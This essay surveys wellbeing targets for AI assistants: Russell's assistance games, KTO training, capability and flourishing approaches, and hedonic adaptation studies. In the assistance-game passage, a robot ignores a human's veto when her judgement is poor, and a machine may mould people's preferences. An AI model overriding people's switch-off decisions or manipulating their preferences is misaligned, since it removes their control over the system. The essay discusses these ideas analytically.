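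Russell argues for targeting preferences on grounds of safety. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People rarely specify everything they care about, so a very capable machine could do great damage while pursuing exactly what they wrote down. He proposes that machines should instead pursue our "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. They would learn about them from people's choices, requests, commands and even inaction. Because these preferences are about complete futures, they can reflect how people adapt. For example, a person may prefer a future in which she gets a better job and becomes used to it over one in which she never has it.

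The formal version is an assistance game. A human knows what she wants, and a robot that doesn't know must help her get it. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and updates these probabilities as she acts. Suppose it is considering a change to her holiday plans, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would gain 10 from the change and a 40 per cent chance that she would lose 12. Going ahead is worth 1.2 on average. Letting her veto the change is worth 6, because she would allow it if she stood to gain and block it if she stood to lose. This gives such a robot an incentive to let people switch it off.

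The result depends on how well she judges. If she is wrong a quarter of the time, asking is worth 3.3, still more than going ahead. If she is wrong half the time, asking is worth only 0.6, and the robot does better by ignoring her. If people mispredict how they will adapt, the case for deferring to them could therefore be weaker when the stakes are long-term. Russell also recognises that preferences change, and that a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

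Everyday chatbots came to target people's preferences through training on human ratings. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a second model first learns from raters' comparisons to give each answer a reward that predicts their choices. When two answers' rewards differ by 1, raters are predicted to pick the higher-reward answer 73 per cent of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88 per cent. Training then pushes the chatbot towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. But raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. They are not reporting what they want from their own lives, so "preference" covers much less here than in Russell's proposal.

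### When the ranking depends on the starting point

What people prefer can depend on what they already have, and this reference dependence causes trouble for all of these methods. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to a random half of participants and let them all trade. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half of the mugs should have changed hands, but far fewer did. In one typical round, the median seller wanted $5.75, more than double what the median buyer would pay. The gap persisted when people could learn from trading.

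Suppose an assistant manages a man's working hours. If he works Fridays, he would give up £60 a week to have them off. Losing Fridays off would feel twice as bad to him as gaining them would feel good, but he values money the same way whether he gains or loses it. So if he already has Fridays off, he would demand £120 a week to give them up. His employer offers one rate of extra pay for Friday work, which he loses if he takes the day off.

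| Extra weekly pay for Fridays | If he now has Fridays off | If he now works Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | Prefers the day off, by £70 | Prefers the day off, by £10 |
| £80 | Prefers the day off, by £40 | Prefers to work, by £20 |
| £90 | Prefers the day off, by £30 | Prefers to work, by £30 |
| £100 | Prefers the day off, by £20 | Prefers to work, by £40 |
| £130 | Prefers to work, by £10 | Prefers to work, by £70 |

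Between £60 and £120, the assistant's ranking depends entirely on which schedule counts as the status quo. If he is about to start a new job, either schedule could count, because he may have worked Fridays in his old job while his new contract gives him the day off unless he asks to work. An assistant that fills in the form for him could settle his preference by which box it ticks first.

Parfit discusses a similar puzzle in which he could spend an evening reading *King Lear* or going to a party, and would be glad of whichever he chose. He suggests comparing how strong the preference would be in each case. Comparing the preferences the man would have once settled into each schedule favours the day off at £80 and work at £100. The dividing line is £90, halfway between his two prices. This gives the assistant an answer, but it assumes that the extra £60 he demands as a seller reflects something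 real.

How to value his Fridays off is a harder question, because his choices fit several readings. If doubling the loss is a mistake, the assistant should value Fridays at £60 whatever his current schedule. If he really would suffer twice as much from losing them, it should count that suffering for as long as it lasts. Someone could also argue that people with Fridays off know best what they are worth, and use £120. Reck and Seibold (2026) show in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* that the answer to a real policy question can depend on which reading is right. More German workers retire exactly at the official normal retirement age than financial incentives can explain. Whether paying people to retire later makes them better off depends partly on whether their attachment to that age is a bias or a genuine preference.

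Raising the normal retirement age looks good whether workers' attachment to it is a genuine preference or a bias, at least in the simplest models of loss aversion. In their 2023 working paper, Reck and Seibold explain that a higher official age lowers the amount of leisure people take as their reference point. If the attachment is genuine, workers feel less of a loss when they compare their own retirement with the official one. If it is a bias, they retire less prematurely. Taken literally, the simple model implies that the age should be as high as possible. Reck and Seibold resist that conclusion and show that raising the age can do harm if workers also have a strong reference point for consumption. An assistant using the simple model would likewise recommend lowering the woman's expectations as far as possible, so the temptation to lower them remains when the target is preferences rather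 than feelings.

Correcting for loss aversion with a standard multiplier wouldn't work well either. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,000 American adults and found the usual gap between buying and selling prices for lotteries. But the two prices were at best weakly correlated across people, and the gap had little to do with how people treated losses in gambles. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of a representative American sample would accept gambles that lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students and other laboratory volunteers, had classed 70 to 90 per cent of people as loss averse. An assistant would have to learn how each user treats losses, probably separately for different kinds of thing.

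### A reference point in the training method

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to build prospect theory into the training of language models. In prospect theory the value of an outcome *z*, judged against a reference point *z*₀, is

(*z* − *z*₀)^*α* for gains, and −*λ*(*z*₀ − *z*)^*α* for losses

In experiments with money, the median person had *α* = 0.88 and *λ* = 2.25. A gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $100 has an expected value of $60, but on these figures it is worth only about $30 to the median person, even before allowing for the way people distort probabilities.

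KTO replaces money with a measure of how training has changed the model. For each answer, let *r* be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give it now than before training. An answer that has become twenty times as likely has an *r* of about 3. The reference point *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the answers the model would now give, which measures how far it has drifted overall. The method then scores answers like this:

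score of an answer labelled good = *σ*(*β*(*r* − *z*₀))

score of an answer labelled bad = *σ*(*β*(*z*₀ − *r*))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how steep it is. Training raises the scores by minimising a "loss", or measure of error. With *β* = 1, a good answer with *r* = 3 scores 0.88 if the model has drifted by 1, but only 0.5 if it has drifted by 3. The model therefore can't make progress by raising *r* indiscriminately, and has to learn what makes the good answers good.

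Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. It matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5 with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. Removing the reference point cut the KTO score to 49.5. So the shape of the training objective matters, and including a reference point can help.

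None of this shows whether the model's users are better off. The reference point measures how far the model has drifted from its earlier version, not a user's salary, health or expectations. KTO also gives good and bad answers equal weight by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving good answers slightly more weight usually worked best, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They write that the curve for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". One of their proofs is more directly relevant to welfare. It shows that, with a fixed reference point, two sets of rewards can predict exactly the same choices between answers but imply different values for those answers, so knowing which answer someone prefers doesn't reveal how good either one is for her.

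*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) keeps the analogy but changes the training method to include another part of prospect theory, that people distort probabilities and tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues note that training on fresh answers from the current model can achieve better performance than training on a fixed collection, as KTO originally did. Their variant closed that gap on an instruction-following test when the fixed data were good enough. They assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's answers the same way they distort the probabilities of winning money, but better performance doesn't show that this assumption is true.

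### Are preferences the right place to start?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI research has been wrong to treat preferences as basic. People construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health, and a ranking of options leaves these out. An AI that knows only that someone chose one job over another can't tell whether she cared about the pay or the colleagues, so it will guess badly about the next job. The weak link between people's buying and selling prices is consistent with this view, because the two should at least rise and fall together if people had a stored price for each thing.

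Sometimes a person's reasons don't produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent, because adding a small sum of money to one side wouldn't settle the choice. A utility function gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or rate them equal, even if she does neither.

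Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to treating preferences as fixed and independent of other people. People's wants can drift, or change as people learn, reflect or deliberately take up a new way of life. People with poor options sometimes come to want less. Other people also shape what a person wants. Parents want their children to be well, and some wants come from social norms that may be oppressive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant follow standards for what makes a good assistant, which society would have to negotiate. Such an assistant would help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and would let a person's values develop without manipulating them.

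Defenders of preferences have several replies, some of which come from the critics. When people's wants change because they learn something, the AI can aim at what they would want if informed. It can also model how wants depend on other people, for example by including a term for a child's utility in the parent's utility function. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people can usually weigh cost against quality, and using a single score does little harm. An AI can also treat what people say and choose as evidence about what matters to them, without treating it as conclusive.

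These replies answer the objection that preferences are asocial better than the objection that they are static. A person who has taken up a new way of life may be just as well informed as before and want different things, and more information won't settle which wants an AI should serve. But the proposed alternative still relies partly on preferences. A good assistant has to learn what its user wants, and people negotiating the standards for good assistants will presumably argue for the ones they prefer.

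### What the woman would choose

An assistant that asked the woman what she wants would put the pain relief and the pay rise at the top. Suppose the rise is worth £3,000 a year and she would give up all of it to be free of pain. She might give up only £500 a year to restore her hand, because she stopped missing it long ago. Before she lost the use of it, she might have refused £50,000 a year to give it up. An assistant would rank the hand third if it started from her present state, but above the pay rise, and perhaps above the pain relief, if it started from her earlier one.

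Informing her could also move the hand operation up her ranking. If she tried out what she could do with two good hands, and learned that the pleasure of a pay rise tends to fade, she might well choose the operation over the money. Her informed ranking would then be pain relief, hand operation, pay rise, training. The ranking would still be hers, and she might reasonably keep the pay rise second because she wants to support her family, even if it does little for her mood.

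The training ranks last by her present wants, but a summative target could rank it higher, because each unfulfilled want counts as a negative number and the training would remove many of them. Heathwood describes a more extreme offer, in which a billionaire gives you a new city, new friends, a new career and a pill that gradually makes you want them all. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him by the standard of the wants he would then have, but he still wouldn't take the offer.

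## Targeting goods that count whatever people feel

The woman with the injured hand stopped missing the use of it years ago, so the operation scores poorly on a target based on what she wants now. An objective-list target is based on what she can do and what kind of life she leads. On this view, a working hand is good for her, and no less so because she has got used to living without one.

### The contented poor

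The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the best-known argument for looking beyond feelings and wants. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because religion, propaganda or custom has taught him to be. Sen doesn't think the man is doing well just because he is satisfied. He accepts that happiness helps make a life good, but thinks other things do too.

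Sen says much the same about desires. The "defeated and the downtrodden" lose the courage to want things that luckier people confidently want, so a destitute man may get everything he dares to want and still have very little. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to question their situation. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has come to want less because her options are poor, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

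As an argument against happiness as the only good, Sen's case has four steps:

1. A person can be ill, poor and overworked and still be happy, because he has adapted.
2. Such a person is not doing well.
3. If happiness were the only thing that made a life go well, he would be doing well.
4. So happiness is not the only thing that makes a life go well.

The conclusion follows, so a hedonist has to reject one of the first two steps. The third only says what hedonism is.

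The first step is partly a factual claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) uses data on almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Their life satisfaction fell when they became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. But they lived in a rich country and many had once been better off, whereas Sen worries most about people who have been poor all their lives.

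Reports of illness give another test. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared what people said with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that self-reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. People may have adapted to being ill, or a doctor may never have examined them. Sen has often pointed to the Indian state of Kerala, where people live unusually long and are well schooled but report the most illness. The pattern was still there in 2018, when Kerala had 294 reported illnesses per 1,000 people, against 79 in India as a whole (*Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, 2024). Kerala's older population probably explains some of the gap. But *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian,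 Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) found that Indians with no education reported more illness than the most educated, the opposite of what Sen's view would suggest.

Even if Sen's man calls himself satisfied, he may not feel happy. Someone who works fourteen hours a day while ill probably spends much of the day tired or in pain. If researchers asked him how he felt at random moments, they might well find misery that his overall rating leaves out. If so, Sen has found a fault in satisfaction as a measure, and a hedonist can agree with him.

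The argument threatens happiness as a target only if the man really feels well all day. Hedonists can then reject the second step. They can say that we are thinking of what the illness will do to him later, or of his children, or that we are angry with the people who exploit him, who wrong him whether or not he minds. Even setting all this aside, many people will still think his life lacks something. A convinced hedonist won't, and Sen has no further argument that would persuade one.

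Other theories can accept Sen's verdict on the man without accepting a list of goods. For Sumner, the man's satisfaction isn't authentic, because other people conditioned him into it. Someone who targets informed preferences would ask what he would want if he knew how else he could live. So Sen's case is a very strong reason not to take deprived people's ratings or present wants at face value, but a weaker reason to reject happiness as the target. It also doesn't establish which goods to target instead.

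Sen distinguishes valuing happiness itself from using it only to rank options, and his example fits adaptation well. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a woman gets 6 units of pleasure from a small flat in her first year and would get 8 from a large one. By the second year, every home pleases her less, and the figures fall to 3 and 5. If she moves from the small flat to the large one between the two years, her pleasure falls from 6 to 5. Someone who values the pleasure itself must say she is worse off, but someone who uses pleasure only to rank the flats must say she is better off, because she prefers the large one in both years.

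### Having a good and being able to have it

Sen doesn't think that possessions belong on the list either. He compares two poor men, one of whom earns and eats more but is more undernourished, because he has a parasitic disease and a fast metabolism. Food matters for what it lets people do and be, such as being well nourished. Sen calls these doings and beings *functionings*, and people's ability to achieve them their *capabilities*. Someone who is fasting may be as hungry as someone who is starving, but he could choose to eat, so he has a capability that the starving person lacks.

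Nussbaum turned this idea into a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, meaning the ability to plan one's own life; affiliation with other people; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. She argues that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold on each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. For adults, she generally aims at the capability rather than the functioning, so a woman who has time to play may still choose to work all weekend.

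An assistant that aimed at functioning would try to get the woman's hand repaired. One that aimed at capability would find a surgeon, cover the cost and explain the recovery, then let her decide. It wouldn't need to know what she ought to want. If she said no this year and changed her mind the next, she could still have the operation.

But people who have adapted to a loss are the least likely to take up such an offer, so an assistant could secure the capability without changing anything in her life. Whether it has secured the capability depends on what counts as being able to do something. Nussbaum quotes a woman who makes videos with other poor women in India. The woman said that seeing women like themselves as health workers gave viewers the confidence to try something new. If a person needs such confidence before an option is real, an assistant should encourage her as well as pay. At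 some point encouragement becomes pressure, and the idea of capability is no guide to where. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams also asked what constitutes a capability. Some new options add little, and the choice of a twentieth brand of washing powder, for example, would hardly count as one.

In the background model, a target of this kind depends only on *x*, the person's circumstances. A permanent rise of 10 in *x* counts for 10 in every period, or 100 after ten periods, against about 20 on a hedonic target. Lowering her reference point counts for nothing, so an assistant has no reason to talk someone into expecting less. The drawback is that a good still counts in full after it has stopped benefiting her.

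Other people's circumstances still matter a little. Sen cites Adam Smith's observation that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local custom. The capability is the same everywhere, but a person in a richer town needs more expensive clothes to have it.

### Who writes the list, and who weighs it

Sen never fixed a list of capabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Sen calls this deliberate "under-theorization" and says it prompted Nussbaum to develop her own version. Her list is more useful to an engineer, but easier to criticise. The philosopher Alison Jaggar argued that Nussbaum paid too little attention to unequal power, which is a serious worry about any list that a few well-placed people write for everybody else.

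We can rank some options without deciding how much weight each good deserves. Suppose a man's assistant has found him three jobs. The first scores 7 for health and 5 for friendship, the second 6 and 4, and the third 9 and 3. The first job is better than the second whatever the weights, because it scores higher on both goods. Sen calls this kind of ranking a dominance partial ordering. It is partial because it can't rank the first job against the third. The third is better only if health deserves more than half of the weight, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about which job is better. An honest assistant would tell the man that the choice depends on this weight, and let him decide.

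### Goods that leave a person cold

An objective list can also include things the person doesn't care about. A retired accountant's AI assistant might keep teaching him medieval history, so that he learns a lot but is bored throughout. If knowledge is good for him whatever he feels, the assistant has improved his life. The philosopher Peter Railton called the view that a person's good might not engage him at all "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good."

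Hybrid views try to answer this objection. Parfit suggested that hedonists and list theorists might each be half right, and that what is good for someone is to have real goods, such as knowledge or love, and also to want and enjoy them. On a strict version, the accountant's history does not benefit him, and neither does blissful contact with imaginary friends in an experience machine. On a weaker version, a good has some value on its own and more if the person enjoys it.

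Once a person adapts to a good, it matters a great deal whether a hybrid view requires her to *enjoy* it or to *endorse* it. Suppose a good is worth 10 per period to someone who has it and fully enjoys it. Her enjoyment then halves every period, but when she thinks about the good, she is just as glad to have it as before.

| How the good counts | Total after ten periods |
|---|---|
| In full, whatever she feels | 100 |
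| Half in full, half in proportion to enjoyment | 60 |
| Only in proportion to enjoyment | 20 |
| Only as far as she endorses it | 100 |

The mother whose son recovered from a serious illness fits the last row, since she values his recovery long after the elation has gone. Endorsement therefore seems the better condition, but it brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, because a woman who has learned that women don't need to read may not endorse her own reading lessons.

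The capability approach has the same problem if it counts whatever people choose from their options as good for them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that the approach sometimes amounts to a desire-fulfilment view, in which case adaptation affects it too.

### Flourishing as a goal for AI

AI researchers who favour this kind of target usually call it flourishing. In their 2026 proposal for positive alignment, Laukkonen and colleagues argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can satisfy every safety rule without doing anyone much good. They want AI that stays safe and actively supports human and ecological flourishing, which they take to include health, satisfaction, purpose, virtue and close relationships, with details that vary between cultures and stages of life. They decline to choose among theories of wellbeing,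 because the goods in each theory help to produce those in the others. For example, a person who becomes more disciplined may reach goals she cares about and be happier for it.

To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide what an AI should pursue, and they distinguish guidance a person has asked for from goals that experts impose. One user could choose an assistant that holds her to her long-term plans, perhaps as a mode she switches on, while another could choose one that simply follows instructions. They also want many institutions to share oversight, so that no single company defines the good life for everyone.

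This answer is attractive for a person who knows her options, but it works much less well for Sen's contented man, who would probably ask his assistant for very little. Laukkonen and colleagues reject satisfying every preference regardless of whether it is appropriate, but they don't say when an AI may resist what a user says she wants. Refusing to choose a theory doesn't help here, because the theories disagree about this case.

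The measurements they propose would at least detect adaptation. They call for studies that follow people over time and track mood and loneliness along with autonomy, skill and resilience. Such a study could show that a man's pleasure in his new job had faded but that he was now much better at running his own affairs.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further towards a formula. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and pair survey answers with records such as sickness absence or time spent with other people. Each dimension gets a weight, which they want the public and affected groups to help set. They then define

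return on flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ resources invested

To pass, a project must have a positive total, keep every important dimension at or above an agreed threshold, and cause no affected group an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold up under different weights and time horizons. In the paper's invented example, a firm introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning, so the firm would have to redesign the project before extending it.

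Ruan and colleagues also describe something very close to adaptation. A person's loneliness score may stay the same while she spends fewer hours with people she loves and has fewer people to call when she is ill. Comparing what people report with what they do is a good way to catch this, but the comparison alone can't show whether she has adapted, has changed what she means by her answers, or never wanted so much company.

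The formula itself handles adaptation less well. If a better flat makes a woman happier but the effect then fades completely, comparing the start with the end shows no benefit. Adding up flourishing over time, as the WELLBY does for life satisfaction, would count the extra happiness she had in between. Ruan and colleagues haven't yet tested their framework in the field, and they say it isn't ready to be used as a reward for an AI.

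### What the benchmarks score

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo directs. It tests language models with 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of the questions have a fixed correct answer, including exam questions on anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, and other language models, acting as experts on each dimension, grade the replies. A reply about retirement savings can also earn marks for relationships if it suggests talking to the family.

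The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven dimension scores and takes the seventh root. A very low score on one dimension therefore lowers the overall score more than it would in an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3 scored 72, the highest of the first 28 models evaluated. Hilliard and colleagues set the threshold for strong alignment at 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

The choice of dimensions mattered more than the choice of average. Model o3 scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on the other six dimensions. An ordinary average of all seven scores would be 73, while a geometric mean without faith would be 78. The other six dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its basic parts. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because of research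 by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

Gloo now also scores models against a Christian version of the same dimensions. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) gives the latest results, for 36 models in June 2026. The best general scores were 83 to 84. Every model scored 4 to 19 points lower on the Christian version, and none scored above 78 on it. Scores fell by an average of 30 points on faith but only 6 on health. People with different ideas of a good life seem to agree much more about health than about meaning or God.

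Changes in these scores over time are hard to interpret. Only five models were tested in both December 2025 and June 2026, and Gloo can't rule out changes in the models that do the grading. But such changes can't explain why GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions fell from 83 to 37 per cent.

The benchmark wouldn't detect adaptation, because it scores a model's answers rather than the effects of following them. A model could score well by advising a user to spend money on friends instead of a bigger car, but its score would be the same whether the advice made her happier for a week, for life or not at all. Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar complaint about single-question tests.

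ImpactBench uses longer exchanges but has the same gap. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes how experts propose measures, which researchers then apply to simulated conversations. All 14 systems in the results scored higher on avoiding harm than on actively benefiting people, by 3.9 to 21.6 percentage points. This supports the complaint that developers have put more work into preventing harm, but the results don't capture adaptation because simulated users can't get used to anything.

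### The woman's options on this target

An assistant with an objective-list target would put the hand operation and the pain relief at the top. Both improve her bodily health, and the operation counts in full even though she no longer feels the lack. Which comes first depends on what each would let her do. If pain keeps her from sleeping, working and seeing friends, relieving it would give her more of the goods on the list. The pay rise comes third because money is only a means, unless she can't afford food or rent. The training comes last because it gives her nothing she didn't have before, though a perfectionist might give it some credit if it made her more patient.

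On a hybrid view that requires endorsement, the pain relief would clearly come first, because she already wants it and may never come to care about the hand. Many disabled people would also question the assumption that she is worse off without it. If the assistant offers her the operation and she turns it down, the offer is a success if the target is capability but a failure if the target is functioning.

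## Do people return to their earlier happiness after life changes?

The calculations for the woman's pay rise, hand operation and training were based on the assumption that people adapt to all three completely and at the same speed. Many psychologists once believed something close to this about life changes in general. Most gave it up in the 2000s, when studies that had followed thousands of people for years showed that the effects of some changes on happiness fade within a couple of years, while the effects of others hardly fade at all.

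### Lottery winners and accident victims

In *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners got less pleasure than the controls from everyday things such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke.

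The study's figures don't support the claim that money can't buy happiness, though journalists often cite the study as proof, as in The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident*. Nor do they support the claim, which some people add, that paralysis hardly reduces happiness. Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006) that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which most psychologists would call a large difference. Brickman and his co-authors wrote only that the victims were happier than one might have expected, because their average was above the middle of the scale. That suggests outsiders overestimate how bad paralysis is, but it doesn't show that paralysed people recover their earlier happiness.

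The result for the winners is weak because the groups were small. With 22 people in each, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study would have missed a real effect of that size about half of the time. Nobody had measured these people's happiness beforehand. The comparison would understate the accident victims' loss if they had been unusually active and cheerful, and the winners' gain if they had been gloomier than their neighbours.

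### Why heritable does not mean fixed

The psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen introduced the term "set point" in 1996, in a study of more than 2,000 twins from Minnesota. They retested some of the twins about ten years after the first questionnaire. A person's new wellbeing score correlated 0.50 with their own earlier score. One twin's new score correlated 0.40 with the other twin's earlier score if the twins were identical, but only 0.07 if they were fraternal.

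Lykken and Tellegen treated the 0.50 as the share of wellbeing that is stable. Because identical twins share their genes, they treated the 0.40 as the share that is both stable and genetic. Since 0.40 is 80 per cent of 0.50, they concluded that the stable part of wellbeing is about 80 per cent heritable. They added that trying to be happier may be "as futile as trying to be taller".

The 80 per cent applies only to the stable part of the differences in happiness between people. If that part is half of the total, genes explain 40 per cent of the differences at any one time. This is at the top of the usual range of 30 to 40 per cent given in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, a research review by Luhmann and Intelisano (2018).

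Even if happiness were 100 per cent heritable, people's happiness could still change. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a given population is due to genetic differences. If an AI raised everyone's happiness by two points, the differences between people would stay the same, and so would the heritability. Height is highly heritable, yet average height in many countries rose by several centimetres in the twentieth century, mostly because children ate better and were ill less often. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that heritability is higher where everyone lives in similar conditions, because circumstances then account for less of the difference between people.

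Genes can also affect happiness through circumstances. A cheerful child may make friends easily, and the friends may help keep her cheerful as an adult. Twin researchers would count that as a genetic effect, but an assistant that helped a shyer person find friends might still make him happier.

Lykken and Tellegen also found that income, education and marital status each explained no more than about 3 per cent of the differences in wellbeing, and concluded that circumstances hardly matter. But a rare misfortune can be terrible for the people it strikes and still explain very little of the differences across a population. If 2 per cent of people had a disability that lowered their wellbeing by 1.2 standard deviations, it would explain less than 3 per cent of the differences. Lykken later withdrew the remark that trying to be happier may be as futile as trying to be taller.

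### Following people through the event

The German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed the same people every year since 1984, asking them to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Some of them marry, lose a job or become ill between interviews, so researchers can compare each person's later ratings with those they gave before they knew the event was coming.

*Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) used 15 years of data from this panel, covering more than 24,000 people. Of these, 1,761 married during the study and stayed married. From the year before the wedding to the year after it, their satisfaction was 0.23 points above their earlier baseline. From two years after the wedding, the difference was practically zero (−0.006).

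The choice of baseline year matters a great deal because people can react to an event before it happens. Satisfaction had already risen by 0.18 points in the year before the wedding, so a researcher who used that year as the baseline would have concluded that marriage lowers satisfaction by nearly 0.2 points. A woman whose husband is dying may already be miserable a year before his death, and using that year as her baseline would make her later recovery look more complete than it is.

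The other is selection. People who went on to marry were already 0.28 points more satisfied than the average respondent at least two years before the wedding. A survey that compared married and single people at one moment would credit marriage with that difference. (Living together first might have raised the baseline too, but allowing for it doesn't turn up a lasting boost either.)

People's long-run changes varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.98 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, about three in ten people ended up at least half a point above their old baseline, and about as many at least half a point below it. Lucas and colleagues calculate that someone who began with average satisfaction and gained one standard deviation would move from the 45th percentile of the population to the 75th.

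People whose satisfaction rose most around the wedding were usually still happier years later, with a correlation of 0.88 between the initial and lasting changes. Ratings from the first year overestimate how much people will gain on average, but they are a good guide to who will gain. An assistant that tracked one user's reactions could use them to predict whether that user will gain. People who were less satisfied before marrying also gained more, perhaps because more satisfied people already had plenty of company.

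### Widowhood, unemployment and disability

The same panel gave less comforting results for bad events. Diener and colleagues report that widows and widowers recovered a long way from their lowest point over about eight years, but did not quite return to their earlier level of happiness.

How fast people adapt makes a big difference to the total happiness they gain or lose. If nine tenths of a loss fades over eight years, *k* in the background model is about 0.25 a year, and the total loss is four times the first year's. If nine tenths of the boost from marriage fades in two years, *k* is about 0.68, and the total gain is only one and a half times the first year's. A person can therefore adapt to both events and still lose far more happiness overall than she gained from marrying.

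People who lost their jobs also stayed less satisfied for years, even after they found new ones. Diener and colleagues say they don't know why. If the finding is right, an assistant that helps someone keep her job does more for her than one that finds her an equally good job six months after she loses it.

Richard Lucas studied disability using two national panels that followed people for an average of seven years before its onset and seven years after. People officially certified as 100 per cent disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before, with very little sign of recovery. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more recovery in *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), which used British data. They estimated that people recover about half of the initial loss after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one.

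When only half of a loss fades, the permanent half makes up most of the total loss over time. Suppose a disability initially lowers a man's satisfaction by one point, and half of this loss is permanent while the other half shrinks by 50 per cent every year. Over 20 years he loses 11 WELLBYs, 10 of them from the permanent half. If he adapted completely at the same rate, he would lose 2, and if he didn't adapt at all, he would lose 20.

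These studies follow people who become disabled rather than people who recover, so they are only indirect evidence about the woman's hand operation. An injured hand is also much milder than a disability certified at 100 per cent. Still, the studies make it less likely that she has adapted as fully as described in the example.

### Five revisions

By 2006 Diener and colleagues thought that the treadmill theory needed five changes:

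1. The baseline is usually positive, not neutral. In the World Values Survey, 80 per cent of respondents said that they were very or quite happy.
2. People have different baselines, partly because of inborn temperament.
3. One person can have several baselines, because pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move separately. In an Australian panel, people's unpleasant feelings correlated 0.48 with their own unpleasant feelings eight years earlier, but for pleasant feelings the figure was only 0.23.
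4. Baselines can change. Over 17 years of the German panel, 24 per cent of people had a significantly different average satisfaction in the last five years from the one they had in the first five.
5. People differ in how far they adapt to the same event, as the newlyweds did.

They also pointed to differences between countries. Around 2000, Canadians rated their satisfaction at 7.85 out of 10 and Russians at 4.65. Such a gap would be hard to explain if people adapted completely to their living conditions, though people in different countries may also use the scale differently.

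Under the revised theory, not every benefit fades, so an AI has much more room to do lasting good. The work is also harder to plan, because a benefit that lasts for one user may fade for another.

### Later tests

In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues found more adaptation than the revisions might suggest. Using 20 years of data from the German panel, they could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or a layoff. Unemployment was the exception, as men showed little sign of adapting to it.

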